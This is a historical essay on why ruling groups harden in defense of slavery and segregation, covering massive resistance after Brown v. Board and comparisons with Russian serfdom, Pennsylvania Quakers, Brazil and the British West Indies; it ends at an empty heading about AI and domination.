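Suppose a town has 100 voters, of whom 60 would accept a small change to a local practice and 40 oppose any change. When critics attack the practice, the 40 begin to vote on that issue alone. One candidate says he could accept the small change. His rival calls him a traitor and promises to resist. The other 60 voters still vote on roads, and because the two candidates are equally good on roads, they split evenly. The rival wins by 70 votes to 30, although most voters agreed with his opponent about the change.

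At the next election both candidates promise to resist, so one of them has to offer more to win votes. He might promise to close the schools or go to jail rather than let the schools change, and he can now call plain resistance weak. The town's politics has become much more extreme, although none of the 100 voters has changed his mind about the practice.

The result depends on the 40 caring more than the 60, because the moderate would win by 60 to 40 if everyone voted based on the practice. Something must also make the 40 pay attention, as *Brown* plainly did in the South. *How Brown Changed Race Relations* (Klarman, 1994) cites a survey from the summer of 1955 in which 60 percent of white Southerners had discussed the ruling in the past week, compared with 17 percent of white Northerners. A third of the Southerners thought segregation was a more important issue than crime, atomic bombs and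 high taxes.

### Southern elections before *Brown*

Michael Klarman, a law professor and historian, argues that *Brown* helped end segregation mainly by making its defenders more extreme. In his account, the ruling united white resistance, which put extremists into office. They used violence against peaceful demonstrators, and northern whites saw it on television and demanded the laws that ended legal segregation. Klarman put these steps together, and he acknowledges that other historians had already documented each one.

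For the argument to hold, white resistance must have been weaker before 1954, and election results mostly support this. After President Harry Truman proposed civil rights laws in 1948, some Southern Democrats ran their own presidential candidate, Strom Thurmond, in protest. These "Dixiecrats" carried four states, all states where they controlled the Democratic Party organization and could run under its name. They won only 16.5 percent of the vote in Arkansas and 10.3 percent in Virginia, two states that later led the resistance to *Brown*.

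Meanwhile, candidates who talked about roads, schools and pensions kept winning. Big Jim Folsom of Alabama spoke of "fellowship and brotherly love" between the races and worked to equalize the pay of Black and white teachers. He easily won the Democratic nomination for governor in 1946 and again in 1954.

In 1950 Frank Porter Graham, perhaps the best-known liberal in the South, led Willis Smith by 48.9 percent to 40.5 in the first round of North Carolina's Democratic primary for the Senate. Smith was about to withdraw when, on June 5, the Supreme Court ruled against segregation in graduate schools and on railroads. He demanded a runoff, wrote to voters across the state about the rulings, and won. Graham still got more than 48 percent in the runoff, so the more extreme candidate could win without many voters changing sides.

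### The bidding after 1954

Early in 1954 Birmingham, Alabama, repealed its ban on interracial sports so that the Brooklyn Dodgers, Jackie Robinson's team, could play there in spring training. Within two weeks of *Brown*, the city's voters restored the ban by three to one. In 1952 Mississippi's voters rejected an amendment meant to reduce Black voting, but by the end of 1955 they had approved it by five to one. Alabama's governor, Jim Folsom, called the legislature's attempt to nullify *Brown* "just a bunch of hogwash", and in 1956 he lost a race for a party post by three to one. Two North Carolina congressmen lost their primaries that year after declining to sign the Southern Manifesto, in which Southern members of Congress condemned *Brown*.

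This campaign against the ruling, known as massive resistance, broke up the alliances of poor whites and Black voters that had elected men like Folsom. Poor whites had the most reason to feel threatened, because richer families lived in neighborhoods where the schools would stay white anyway. Under the plans for Little Rock and New Orleans, only poorer whites would share schools with Black children. In a 1958 vote in Norfolk, Virginia, poorer whites favored closing the schools over integrating them by nine to one, while richer whites split evenly.

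Rural counties with large Black populations had the most committed segregationists and more than their share of seats in the legislatures. States often counted Black residents when they distributed seats but kept them from voting, which gave white voters in those counties extra representation. The three-fifths clause had once given slaveholders a similar advantage in Congress. In Virginia, rural legislators could therefore overrule the suburbs. When Arlington County's elected school board published a plan for desegregation, the legislature took away the county's right to elect its board.

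Arkansas shows how quickly a moderate could start competing to be the firmer defender of segregation. Orval Faubus won the governorship in 1954 by promising better schools and pensions, and he appointed Black members to the state party's central committee. In 1956 a leading segregationist, Jim Johnson, ran against him and called him soft, and a poll showed white opinion moving Johnson's way. Then politicians from other states came to Little Rock, including Governor Marvin Griffin of Georgia, who said he was shocked that any governor with troops would allow integration. Faubus later recalled people stopping him in the street to ask why Arkansas's schools were integrating when Georgia's weren't.

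In September 1957, Arkansas governor Orval Faubus sent the National Guard to keep Black students out of a Little Rock high school. President Dwight Eisenhower responded by sending federal troops, and even many white moderates who had resented Faubus rallied around him. Faubus won four more terms, although Arkansas governors usually served no more than two.

George Wallace of Alabama learned the same lesson by losing. He had been an ally of Folsom's, and when he ran for governor in 1958 he gently repudiated the Ku Klux Klan. John Patterson, who had the Klan's endorsement and had shut down the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) in the state, beat him easily. Wallace vowed that nobody would take a harder line on race than he did again. In 1962 he promised to stand in the schoolhouse door to stop integration, and he won more votes than any previous candidate for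 governor in Alabama's history.

Some of this defiance was staged. Wallace blocked the door of the University of Alabama, then stepped aside as he had planned. Ross Barnett of Mississippi announced on television that he would go to prison before he let James Meredith, a Black student, enter the state university. When he faced a real threat of prison, he arranged with the Kennedy administration to give way to a show of force. He lost control of events, and two people died in the riot that broke out. Barnett's popularity didn't suffer, and the next year his lieutenant governor won the governorship by advertising that he had physically blocked Meredith himself.

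### Whether the moderates had to lose

*Why Massive Resistance* (Klarman, 2005) gives three reasons for the moderates' defeat. Opponents of *Brown* were more committed than the whites who accepted it, they used state and local government to destroy dissent, and unfair apportionment gave extra power to the rural districts where racism was worst. The 40 voters in the example had only the first advantage.

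Badger (2005), in *Brown and Backlash*, puts more of the blame on the moderates. He argues that conservative resistance to racial change was entrenched before 1954, and that moderate politicians were too afraid of losing elections to plan gradual reform. In his view, massive resistance became inevitable only because liberal leaders were timid and fatalistic.

Badger's first point can be reconciled with Klarman's election results, because Folsom's voters may have been firm segregationists all along who had no reason to vote on segregation until a court threatened it. His second point is harder to test. Folsom's defeat shows that any one moderate had reason to be afraid, but Folsom was nearly alone. Senators William Fulbright, Lister Hill and John Sparkman, all moderates by Southern standards, signed the Southern Manifesto. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had all refused to sign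 and had drawn voters' attention to school closures before the segregationists could focus it on integration. The vote in Norfolk suggests that this would not have won over many poor whites.

Politicians also had some choice about how far to go. *Anatomy of Judicial Backlash* (2018) compares Mississippi, Louisiana, Virginia and Arkansas and attributes their differences as much to their leaders' strategic choices as to white voters' prejudice. Klarman himself thinks that Faubus, for example, manufactured an avoidable crisis, since the school board's plan would have admitted only a token number of Black students.

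### Criticism or coercion

*Brown v. Board of Education* criticized segregation, but it was also a court order, so the reaction to it can't show how a ruling group responds to moral criticism alone. Slaveholders could ignore abolitionist pamphlets and keep their slaves, but a school board that defied a federal judge could expect another order and eventually soldiers, as in Little Rock.

The timing of earlier backlashes suggests that coercion mattered more than moral criticism. Criticism of segregation on moral grounds grew during the Second World War, which the United States fought in the name of democracy. NAACP membership rose from 50,000 in 1940 to 450,000 in 1946. White Southerners responded with some violence and later with the Dixiecrat revolt, but segregation didn't yet dominate their elections. The sharpest racial campaigns of those years tended to follow court rulings. After the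 Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, 135,000 Black Georgians registered for the state's 1946 primary, and Eugene Talmadge built his campaign for governor around them.

White communities also differed greatly in how they reacted to the same ruling. In western Texas and the hills of northwest Arkansas, where few Black people lived, schools often complied quickly and without trouble. The Court had condemned segregation there as much as elsewhere, but white families had a smaller stake in it. Shaming experiments better show the effect of criticism alone, because the criticism people read in them doesn't threaten anyone's schools.

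Black civil rights protests may also have provoked white voters, in which case *Brown* may get too much of the blame for massive resistance. Klarman answers that much of the resistance came before the protests. The boycott of segregated buses by Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, became national news only in late February 1956. By then Virginia had voted to let the state pay for private schooling, and Mississippi's Citizens' Councils, local groups formed to defend segregation, claimed 60,000 members. Several Southern cities had also desegregated some facilities before 1954 without a violent response.

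### What white Southerners told pollsters

While these politicians were promising to keep the schools segregated forever, white Southerners were becoming less opposed to integration. When the National Opinion Research Center first asked white Americans in 1942 whether white and Black students should go to the same schools, 30 percent said yes. The share rose to just under half in 1956 and more than 60 percent in 1963. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley's Scientific American article on the surveys, *Attitudes Toward Desegregation*, found that support had risen steadily among whites in both the North and the South.

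*Trends in White Attitudes Toward Negroes* (Schwartz, 1967) reports, by region and level of schooling, how many percentage points support for integrated schools gained between 1956 and 1965.

| Schooling of white respondents | South | North |
| --- | --- | --- |
| College | +27 | +9 |
| High school | +21 | +15 |
| Grade school or less | +17 | +14 |

Support for integrated schools rose faster in the South at every level of education, though it could not rise as much among college-educated Northerners because more than three-quarters of them already supported integration in 1956. Most white Southerners still opposed integrated schools in 1965. Even among those who had been to college, only 53 percent supported them, up from about 26 percent in 1956.

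NORC did not ask the question between 1942 and 1956, so support could have fallen sharply after *Brown* and partly recovered without anyone measuring it. White Southerners may also have given interviewers from a national organization more tolerant answers than they gave their neighbors. But neither problem makes it likely that opinion was hardening between 1956 and 1963, when Faubus, Barnett and Wallace won their biggest victories.

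Gallup found that from 1954 through September 1957, about 7 in 10 Southerners disapproved of *Brown*. In a special survey of the South late in 1957, after federal troops had entered Little Rock, 83 percent disapproved. The increase may reflect a difference between the surveys, but it fits Klarman's view that many white Southerners cared more about outside interference than about segregation.

Schwartz's analysis of a Gallup survey from September 1957 also supports this. Among college-educated white Southerners, the share who wanted integration to come someday, whether gradually or soon, was 48 percentage points higher than the share who approved of the ruling. The difference was 23 points among those with a high school education and 16 among those with less. The 48-point figure is rough because the survey included only 60 college-educated white Southerners. It was also easy to agree to integration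 "gradually", as Virginians had once agreed to gradual emancipation.

A minority of white Southerners were willing to fight integration. According to Klarman, 15 to 25 percent told pollsters they would support violence if it was needed to keep the schools segregated. A politician could build a campaign on that minority if the other voters were divided or cared more about something else.

### Racial propaganda against the Populists

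Outbidding can also begin when a ruling group faces an electoral rival, even without moral criticism. In the 1890s the Populist Party asked poor Southern farmers of both races to vote for an income tax, public ownership of the railroads and cheaper money. The party threatened the Democrats, who had controlled the South since Reconstruction with the votes of rich and poor whites. Historians had long suspected that Democratic newspapers responded by printing more stories of Black crime to win back poor whites.

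Ottinger and Winkler (2022), in *The Political Economy of Propaganda*, tested this with the text of several thousand newspapers. They counted how often "rape" or "rapist" appeared on the same page as a word for Black people, and checked a thousand of the articles by hand to make sure that most were about alleged rapes. People regularly used such stories to justify lynchings. Ottinger and Winkler then compared how the counts changed after the 1892 presidential election in counties where the Populists had won votes and the Democrats had lost ground with how they changed in other counties.

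Newspapers in the threatened counties printed about 20 percent more of the stories than they otherwise would have, or roughly 52 extra articles each over the period studied. A rise in crime or in local hatred could also have caused this increase, so Ottinger and Winkler compared newspapers within the same county. Only the Democratic ones printed more of the stories. The increase was largest around elections and disappeared after the Populist Party collapsed. It was concentrated in richer and more unequal counties, where wealthy Democrats had the most to lose.

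The Populists' moral charge was about money. In their 1892 platform, they said that a few people had "boldly stolen" the fruits of millions of people's labor. Democratic editors answered by changing the subject to race, on which they could expect poor whites to side with them.

Ottinger and Winkler also found that such stories increased sharply in Southern newspapers, but not in others, as the civil rights movement began. They present this as a correlation, since many things were changing at once. By then the threat to segregationist Democrats came from within their national party.

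### Public opinion after gay rights rulings

Klarman thinks court rulings often produce a political backlash, and he extends the argument to gay rights. In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state had to let same-sex couples marry. Only two states had banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions before then, and roughly twenty more did so over the next three years.

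In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), Bishin, Hayes and colleagues tested whether advances in gay rights turn the public against gay people. They used online experiments and studied how opinion responded to real events. They found no opinion backlash in the general public, or even among groups inclined to dislike gay people.

Both findings can be true. Most voters in those twenty states probably already opposed same-sex marriage, and the ruling gave politicians a reason to ask them about it. Laws can become stricter in this way without any change of opinion, much as voters in the example town elected an extremist without changing their views. The stricter laws still stopped gay couples from marrying, even if their neighbors disliked them no more than before.

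But public opinion sometimes turns against a ruling. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. According to Klarman, recent national polls had shown that about 50 percent of Americans favored the death penalty and 40 percent opposed it. The gap grew to 25 points within a few months and to 35 within another year. Crime was rising, and politicians such as Ronald Reagan were campaigning hard against the courts, so the ruling may have caused only part of the change.

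### How repression persuaded the North

By the early 1960s, Martin Luther King Jr. and his colleagues had largely given up on persuading white Southerners and were trying to reach white Northerners. They needed Northerners to see the violence that held segregation in place. In Albany, Georgia, police chief Laurie Pritchett prevented this by arresting demonstrators illegally but peacefully. The country paid little attention, and the Kennedy administration did not step in.

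King chose Birmingham next because Bull Connor ran its police. Connor had left office in 1953 after a sex scandal, but he won back his seat in 1957 with a campaign against integration. In 1961 he won reelection by a landslide and offered the Klan fifteen minutes without police interference to attack the Freedom Riders, who were testing desegregation on interstate buses. By the spring of 1963 he had lost a race for mayor and was about to lose his post, and King refused to wait until Connor was gone. Connor's men turned dogs and high-pressure hoses on the marchers, many of them children.

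The share of Americans who called civil rights the nation's most urgent issue rose about thirteenfold from two months before Birmingham to two months after. In February John F. Kennedy had sent Congress a modest civil rights package. After Birmingham he proposed a far stronger one, which became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The marchers' tactics weren't popular, and only 22 percent of people polled had approved of the Freedom Rides, so the violence against the demonstrators probably moved the public more than the demonstrations did.

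The same thing happened at Selma, Alabama, in 1965. On March 7 Sheriff Jim Clark's posse and state troopers attacked peaceful marchers with clubs, horses and tear gas, and ABC interrupted a film about the Nuremberg trials to show footage of the attack. Eight days later President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law, and Congress passed one that year.

School desegregation in the South followed these laws much more closely than it followed *Brown*.

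| School year | Black children in school with whites, whole South |
| --- | --- |
| 1959–60 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1965–66 | 6.1% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

In 1962–63 no Black child in South Carolina, Alabama or Mississippi attended a public grade school with whites. The Civil Rights Act then let the federal government cut off money to segregated districts, and a 1965 education law made that money much harder to give up. By 1967–68 federal money paid for between 17 and 20 percent of the school budgets in those three states. The attendance figures count a Black child as attending school with whites even if the school had only a few white students, so they overstate how mixed the schools became. The federal courts also became stricter in these years.

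David Garrow, King's biographer, objected in 1994 that this account undervalues *Brown*, which he thought had directly inspired the civil rights movement. Many participants said so. King wrote in 1958 that the ruling had "brought hope to millions", and Fred Shuttlesworth, who led the movement in Birmingham, traced his part in it to *Brown*. Klarman replies that activists gave similar credit to the murder of Emmett Till, a Black teenager killed in Mississippi in 1955, and to the independence of African countries. He also notes that newspapers reported fewer civil rights demonstrations per year in 1957–59 than in 1946–48, which would be surprising if *Brown* had set off a wave of protest.

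But Klarman's own evidence partly supports Garrow. In the summer of 1955, local branches of the NAACP used *Brown* to file about sixty desegregation petitions with school boards in the Deep South. The Citizens' Councils then grew quickly, apparently in response. White resistance in those towns was therefore a reaction both to the ruling and to the Black activists it had encouraged.

Klarman's argument is also weaker for Selma than for Birmingham. *Brown* plainly helped return Connor to office, but Clark kept his job in 1958 in a race where segregation was not openly at issue and his opponent had appeared at a Klan rally. Sheriffs like Clark could have held office in Alabama even without *Brown*. The claim that the violence affected Northern opinion is better supported, because Albany provides a comparison. The same movement made similar demands there, met a restrained police chief, and got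 almost nothing.

Connor, Clark and Wallace answered to white voters in Alabama, who rewarded them for being harsh. According to one of King's aides, Connor expected brutality to make him the most popular politician in the state, and Clark apparently hoped that it would make him governor. But once voters elsewhere had seen the pictures, the repression helped the demonstrators and hurt everyone who wanted to keep segregation. Defenders of slavery had made a similar mistake with the gag rule, which pleased voters at home but alarmed Northerners who had cared little about slavery. In Mississippi, where politicians had gone furthest in defending segregation, the share of eligible Black residents who could vote rose from 6.7 percent in 1964 to 59.4 percent in 1968.

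## Ruling groups that were criticized and did not harden, or hardened and lost

White Southerners hardened their beliefs about slavery and later about segregation. Several possible causes were present both times, including outside critics, money, race and politicians who answered only to white voters. Other owners of unfree people faced only some of these conditions. Russian nobles complained about giving up their serfs but did little else to resist, and Quakers in Pennsylvania freed their slaves under pressure from one another. Brazilian slaveholders held out until 1888 but seldom called slavery good. Sugar planters in the British West Indies fought hard to keep slavery, but Parliament in London voted to abolish it.

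### Russian nobles and Southern planters

*Unfree Labor* (Kolchin, 1990) compared Russian serfdom with American slavery because serfs, who were peasants bound to a noble's land, lived in a position hardly different from a slave's for more than a century before the tsar ended serfdom. In a 1980 article, which *Russian & American Defenses of Servitude* summarizes, Kolchin had already compared how owners defended the two systems.

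Before 1800, few people in Russia or America wrote in defense of bondage, and some in both countries raised the idea of ending it gradually. Owners who defended it used much the same arguments in both places. They said the people they owned were lazy and childlike, that a master's care left them better off than free workers, and that the system wasn't really bondage, or at least not severe bondage. Russian nobles even made a racial case against people of their own nation and church. According to Bunk's *How American Slavery Echoed Russian Serfdom*, some claimed that nobles had white bones and serfs had black ones.

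After 1830 Southerners published a great many unapologetic defenses of slavery, but Russians did not do the same for serfdom. Free-labor ideas had spread among the Russian nobility by the 1840s, and many officials and intellectuals and some serf owners turned against serfdom. No militant movement formed to defend it. In a 1987 review of Kolchin's book for The New York Review of Books, the historian C. Vann Woodward reports that the arguments for slavery and serfdom differed less in content than in tone, depth and subtlety.

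Kolchin gave five reasons for this, one of which was race. White Southerners imagined emancipation as letting aliens loose among them, while a freed serf would be one more Russian peasant. But the story about bones suggests that masters can invent a racial difference where none is visible. Color may have mattered most for persuading whites who owned no slaves, since it gave them a rank to protect.

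Political equality among white men made their rank valuable. Southern whites took "the people" to mean themselves, so free Black citizens threatened all of them. In Russia, peasants were about four-fifths of the country, so nobles could hardly claim that peasants weren't part of the people. The tsars and many of their advisers also wanted serfdom to end eventually, and the nobles couldn't stop them.

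Kolchin's third reason was that Russia had no free press. Southerners could answer abolitionists in newspapers, petitions and public meetings, but a noble who wanted to defend serfdom had no such outlets. But censorship also hampered critics of serfdom, so it explains the lack of public debate better than it explains why the nobles lost conviction.

Southerners also felt that critics were attacking their region as well as their property. Serfdom was not identified with one region, and its critics were other Russians.

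The last reason was that most planters lived among their slaves, while most serf owners lived elsewhere. In 1860 one American owned more than a thousand slaves, while 3,358 Russians owned more than a thousand serfs. Over 80 percent of serfs belonged to someone who owned more than 200, compared with 2.4 percent of American slaves. Serfs fed themselves from their own plots and rarely saw their owner, for whom the estate was mostly a source of income. Southern planters thought of slaveholding as a way of life, and a planter who saw his slaves every day could also picture himself as their protector. Few Russian nobles tried to see themselves that way. The critic Nicholas Turgenev wrote that in Russia *noblesse n'oblige pas* (noble rank carries no duties).

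In Kolchin's view, emancipation therefore threatened the nobles' income but the planters' whole society. This explains persuasively why the stakes differed, but not how much each reason mattered. Kolchin treated the planters' attachment to their way of life as partly a result of the other four conditions. The two countries also differed in ways he didn't list. By the 1850s slavery was more profitable than ever and serfdom was close to bankruptcy, so the nobles had less to defend. When Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, the state also compensated their owners.

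The comparison is more useful for showing that fear of revolt alone does not harden a ruling group. If it did, Russian nobles should have hardened before American slaveholders. Millions of peasants joined the rebellion of 1773–74, which tried to overthrow the nobility, while Nat Turner led about seventy people. Yet the tsar reportedly justified emancipation as a way to free the serfs before they freed themselves.

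Russia also fits poorly with Huntington's theory that people build an ideology when someone challenges the foundations of their institutions. By the 1850s the throne itself was challenging serfdom, about as deep a challenge as the nobles could face, yet they produced no ideology to match the South's. Perhaps a threatened group also needs some hope of winning before it will build one.

### How Pennsylvania's Quakers gave up their slaves

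Quakers governed themselves through local meetings that reported to a yearly meeting, which made the rules. In 1843 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting published *A Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony*, a history of how its members had stopped owning slaves. The Philadelphia Quakers hoped slaveholders would follow their example, so they had a reason to make it look inspiring. But they quoted the old minutes at length, including some that are unflattering to the meeting.

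In 1688 a few German Quakers near Philadelphia protested in writing against buying and keeping slaves. The local meeting found the matter so weighty that it was "not expedient for us to meddle with it here" (reprinted in Bunk). The Yearly Meeting also declined to judge, and took another 88 years to adopt the protesters' position.

| Year | What the Yearly Meeting asked of members | What it did about those who refused |
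| --- | --- | --- |
| 1696 | Do not encourage the import of slaves | Nothing |
| 1715 | Do not import slaves | Had other members advise them |
| 1730 | Be very cautious about buying newly imported slaves | Had local meetings admonish them |
| 1758 | Stop buying and selling slaves, and free those you own | Barred buyers and sellers from business meetings and refused their donations |
| 1774 | Stop giving slaves away or accepting them as gifts, too | Expelled traders who would not make amends, and kept slaveholders out of church work |
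| 1776 | Free your slaves | Expelled them |

The early rules required little of people who already owned slaves. A member who obeyed the rule of 1715 could keep all the slaves he had, and they would be worth more if fewer arrived. Quakers in Chester, southwest of Philadelphia, proposed stricter rules in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. Each time, the Yearly Meeting granted part of their request or repeated its earlier advice.

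It also protected slaveholders from criticism by telling members in 1715 to stop judging one another, in public or in private, for keeping slaves. Benjamin Lay ignored this. One winter Sunday in the 1730s he stood outside a Philadelphia meetinghouse with one leg bare in the snow. When people worried about his health, HistoryNet reports, he told them that they felt nothing for the slaves who went half-dressed in their fields all winter. Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* says the Quakers expelled him for publishing attacks on fellow members, not because they thought his charges were false.

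So for a time the Quakers treated a dissenter somewhat as Southern slaveholders later did. But the Yearly Meeting never taught that slavery was right. In a 1754 letter to its members, it declared that living in comfort off the labor of people "whom violence and cruelty have put in our power" was neither Christian nor just, and it warned that familiarity with an evil biases people's judgment.

John Woolman was a gentler critic than Lay. In 1756 a dying neighbor asked him to write a will leaving a slave to one of the neighbor's children. Woolman declined, explained why, and persuaded the neighbor to free the young man instead. At the Yearly Meeting of 1758 some members still wanted to wait for a better time. Woolman warned them that God might answer "by terrible things in righteousness", and Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* credits the speech with ending the delay. Pennsylvania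 was then at war, which probably made the warning more frightening. The meeting sent Woolman and three others to visit every member who owned slaves.

A slaveholder couldn't dismiss these visitors as outsiders who hated his people. They asked him for one specific act, and he could regain his good standing by signing a paper. Snyder recommends that human rights campaigners take much the same approach. In experiments, people also tend to tolerate criticism of their group better from fellow members than from outsiders.

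Slaveholders also now risked losing their standing in the meeting. Sottile argues in *The Act of Manumission* that wealthy Philadelphia Quakers gave up their slaves first because they cared about their leading places in it. Many had recently left the colonial assembly rather than vote for war, so the meeting was their last source of influence. They could also afford to hire immigrants. Artisans kept their slaves longer because an extra worker could turn a small profit into a good one, and men who had never held a leading position weren't afraid of losing one. Sottile's evidence comes partly from wills that don't record religion, so it shows the pattern more clearly among the city's tradesmen in general than among Quaker tradesmen.

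By 1756 only about a tenth of the Yearly Meeting's leaders owned slaves, which must have made it easier for them to condemn slaveholding two years later. According to EBSCO, Quakers customarily settled questions by general agreement, which let prominent slaveholders delay a decision for decades. But consensus also helped in the end, because nobody could win an office by promising to defend slavery harder than his rivals.

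Expulsions account for little of the change. Philadelphia's monthly meeting expelled seven members in 1778 and one in 1779 for keeping slaves, and reported in 1783 that no member owned any. The Bucks County minutes record about four expulsions. Some slaveholders may have gradually left without being formally expelled.

Some members went further and paid the people they had freed. At New Garden, Pennsylvania, a committee reviewed the case of Caesar, who had worked as a slave for ten years after turning twenty-one. It deducted one year for the cost of nursing him through smallpox and awarded him £5 for each of the other nine. His former owner's heirs agreed to pay, and to let him have the £42 he had been required to set aside as a condition of his freedom.

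Soderlund (1985) found in *Quakers and Slavery* that the Quaker reformers succeeded only after they diluted their goals to win wider support, and that they left later abolitionists a gradual, paternalistic and segregationist model. Carey and Plank, in *Quakers and Abolition*, describe the Quakers as divided over slavery for a very long time. Agreeing to free slaves was easier because it didn't commit Quakers to treating them as equals. None of these Quakers depended on a crop like cotton. Many in the Carolinas could avoid slavery only by moving away.

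### Brazil's slaveholders

Brazil had a large slave economy, and its coffee planters had as much reason to preserve it as Mississippi's cotton planters did. They also had newspapers and a parliament in which landowners were powerful. Yet Brazil produced no equivalent of John C. Calhoun, who defended American slavery as a positive good, which suggests that a large stake and the freedom to defend it are not enough to harden a ruling group's beliefs.

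Brazil produced very few defenses of slavery as a good thing. Its defenders usually treated it as a necessary evil, arguing that the economy couldn't survive without slaves, that the law protected property, or that the country should wait. The novelist and politician José de Alencar was an exception. In the 1860s he publicly defended slavery as an institution that had helped to civilize the country, though even he expected it to fade away in time.

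Joaquim Nabuco, a leading abolitionist, could therefore address his readers as people who already half agreed with him. In *O Abolicionismo* (1883), he wrote of a national conscience, still forming, that saw slavery as a mark of Cain on Brazil's forehead. He also remarked in the first chapter that people had only recently begun to talk of an abolitionist party. Nabuco was writing to persuade, and a campaigner has good reason to tell waverers that the country is coming around, so his book is better evidence of which appeals he thought would work than of what coffee planters believed.

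Political equality may explain why Brazil differed from the South. Southern whites professed that all men were created equal, so they had to explain why slaves didn't count. Brazil was a monarchy that openly ranked people by honor and dependence, so slaveholders could treat slavery as the lowest of many ranks. Race also divided free from enslaved less neatly in Brazil, where free people of color far outnumbered slaves by the 1872 census. And because slavery had existed in every part of the country, for a long time slaveholders could not treat criticism of it as an attack on their own region.

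Foreign pressure played a part in Brazil, but it doesn't seem to have produced a defense of slavery as a positive good. Britain used its navy to force an end to the slave trade to Brazil around 1850, but the argument over slavery itself was mainly among Brazilians. In 1871 parliament freed the children of slave mothers, under conditions that kept many of them working for their mothers' owners for years. It ended slavery in 1888, when slaves had already been leaving plantations in large numbers.

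Brazilian slave owners got no compensation and didn't go to war, which makes it hard to argue that only money kept other slaveholders peaceful. But a defense that never claims a practice is good can still keep it going for a long time. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, 23 years after the United States. *A Campanha Abolicionista* (1924) quotes Nabuco's later remark that nobody knows who did more for abolition, the campaigners or the resisters, those who wanted everything or those who wanted nothing.

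### Compensation for West Indian planters

Sugar planters in Jamaica, Barbados and Britain's other Caribbean colonies had long defended slavery in print. They controlled elected assemblies in the colonies and had friends in the British Parliament. James Blair, who later received the largest single compensation payment, entered the House of Commons in 1818 to protect the planters' interests.

The planters hardened in their actions as well as their writing. In December 1831, four months after Turner's revolt in Virginia, tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica. White colonists blamed the missionaries and wrecked their chapels. In Virginia, many of the men who decided how to respond to a revolt were slaveholders, but Jamaica's future depended on a Parliament in London, and most of the people who elected it owned no slaves. An electoral reform in 1832 had also removed some of the planters'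 allies from Parliament.

Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833. The British government set aside £20 million, about two-fifths of its annual spending, to compensate slave owners, and made more than 40,000 awards. George William Hamilton, a planter in Jamaica, received £11,704 for 671 people, or about £17 each. The enslaved people received nothing. Most had to go on working for their former masters as unpaid "apprentices", an arrangement that was supposed to last four to six years but ended in 1838.

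The payment bought the planters' cooperation without requiring any of them to admit that slavery was wrong. Under Rabin's model, this might work because a man who can keep most of the money has less need of a belief that justifies how he made it. But the planters also had few alternatives. Slaves outnumbered whites in Jamaica by roughly ten to one, so the whites relied on British troops, and they sold their sugar in a British market that favored it. Seceding, as South Carolina did, would probably have ruined them.

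Many owners of West Indian estates lived in Britain. By one of Kolchin's arguments, their absence should have made them as halfhearted as Russian nobles, but they lobbied hard for decades. Absence may have affected how they reacted to defeat more than how they fought, since an owner in London could replace income from sugar with income from government bonds and keep living in the same house.

Freeing the South's slaves would also have cost far more than freeing Britain's. Britain spent £20 million to free roughly 800,000 people, or £25 each. The total was about $96 million at the exchange rate of the time, close to what Dew had calculated for buying and deporting the slaves of Virginia alone. By 1860 the South had nearly four million slaves. Even at £25 each, far below the market price by then, freeing them would have cost some $480 million, or seven to eight years of total federal spending.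 Whites in the lower South had in any case long since lost interest in emancipation on any terms.

### What the cases have in common

The following table sets these groups beside the Southern slaveholders.

| Owners | Stake | Main critics | Freedom to organize a defense | Who held the final decision | What the owners did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American South | Very large: income, rank, safety and way of life | Outsiders, from the 1830s | Wide | Their own state governments, until the war | Praised slavery, silenced critics and seceded |
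| British West Indies | Very large, though absentees risked mainly income | People in Britain, including missionary societies | Wide | The British Parliament | Defended slavery hard, then took payment |
| Russia | Large, but mainly income | Officials, intellectuals and some nobles | Little | The tsar | Grumbled and cooperated |
| Brazil | Large, mainly income | Britain over the slave trade, then Brazilians | Wide | Parliament and the crown, with landowners strong in parliament | Delayed, and mostly called slavery necessary |
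| Pennsylvania Quakers | Modest for merchants, larger for artisans | Their own members | Some, within meetings | Their own Yearly Meeting | Freed their slaves in stages |

The two groups that defended slavery most fiercely both had a very large stake in it, critics they could call outsiders, and wide freedom to organize. Brazilian slaveholders had the stake and the freedom but didn't mount a comparable defense, so those two conditions together don't seem to be enough. They may still be necessary, because neither the Russian nobles, who had little freedom to organize, nor the Quakers, who had a smaller stake, built a movement to defend bondage.

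Outside criticism fits the pattern best, and it is consistent with the survey experiments in Israel and China. But it fits only if Brazil counts as a country criticized from within. Giving more weight to the British navy would make Brazil a country criticized from outside, and the pattern would no longer hold.

Control of the final decision seems to matter more to whether a ruling group wins than to whether it hardens. West Indian planters hardened without that control, while the Quakers had it and reformed. The South and the West Indies are the most useful pair to compare because they shared plantation crops, slavery by race, Protestant critics and many of the same arguments. A legislature the planters didn't control ended slavery in the West Indies within two years of a great revolt, while ending it in the South took a war. The two regions also differed in the number of whites and the cost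 of buying out the owners, so control can't explain the whole difference.

Five cases can't support much more than this. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of them. A pattern is also easy to find by accident. A condition unrelated to hardening, and present or absent in each case by coin toss, would match all five outcomes 1 time in 32. A historian who tried ten such conditions would have about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match, and Kolchin alone lists five conditions to try.

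The cases also influenced one another. Southern planters watched Parliament free the slaves of the West Indies and learned that slavery could be abolished when slaveholders did not control the decision, which may be one reason they resisted federal power so fiercely. Brazilians had seen the American Civil War. The French historian Marc Bloch, whom Woodward quotes, thought comparison was most useful for observing differences. These cases are better used that way, to test claims such as the one about fear of revolt.

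Comparing groups within a single case can sometimes be more informative, because more stays the same. Merchants and artisans in Philadelphia heard the same message from the same Quaker visitors, and the artisans, who needed slave labor more, gave way later. Like the contrast between the upper and lower South, this suggests that people with a larger stake are harder to persuade, although the visitors also paid more attention to the rich.

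## Whether AI, or people empowered by it, would rationalize domination

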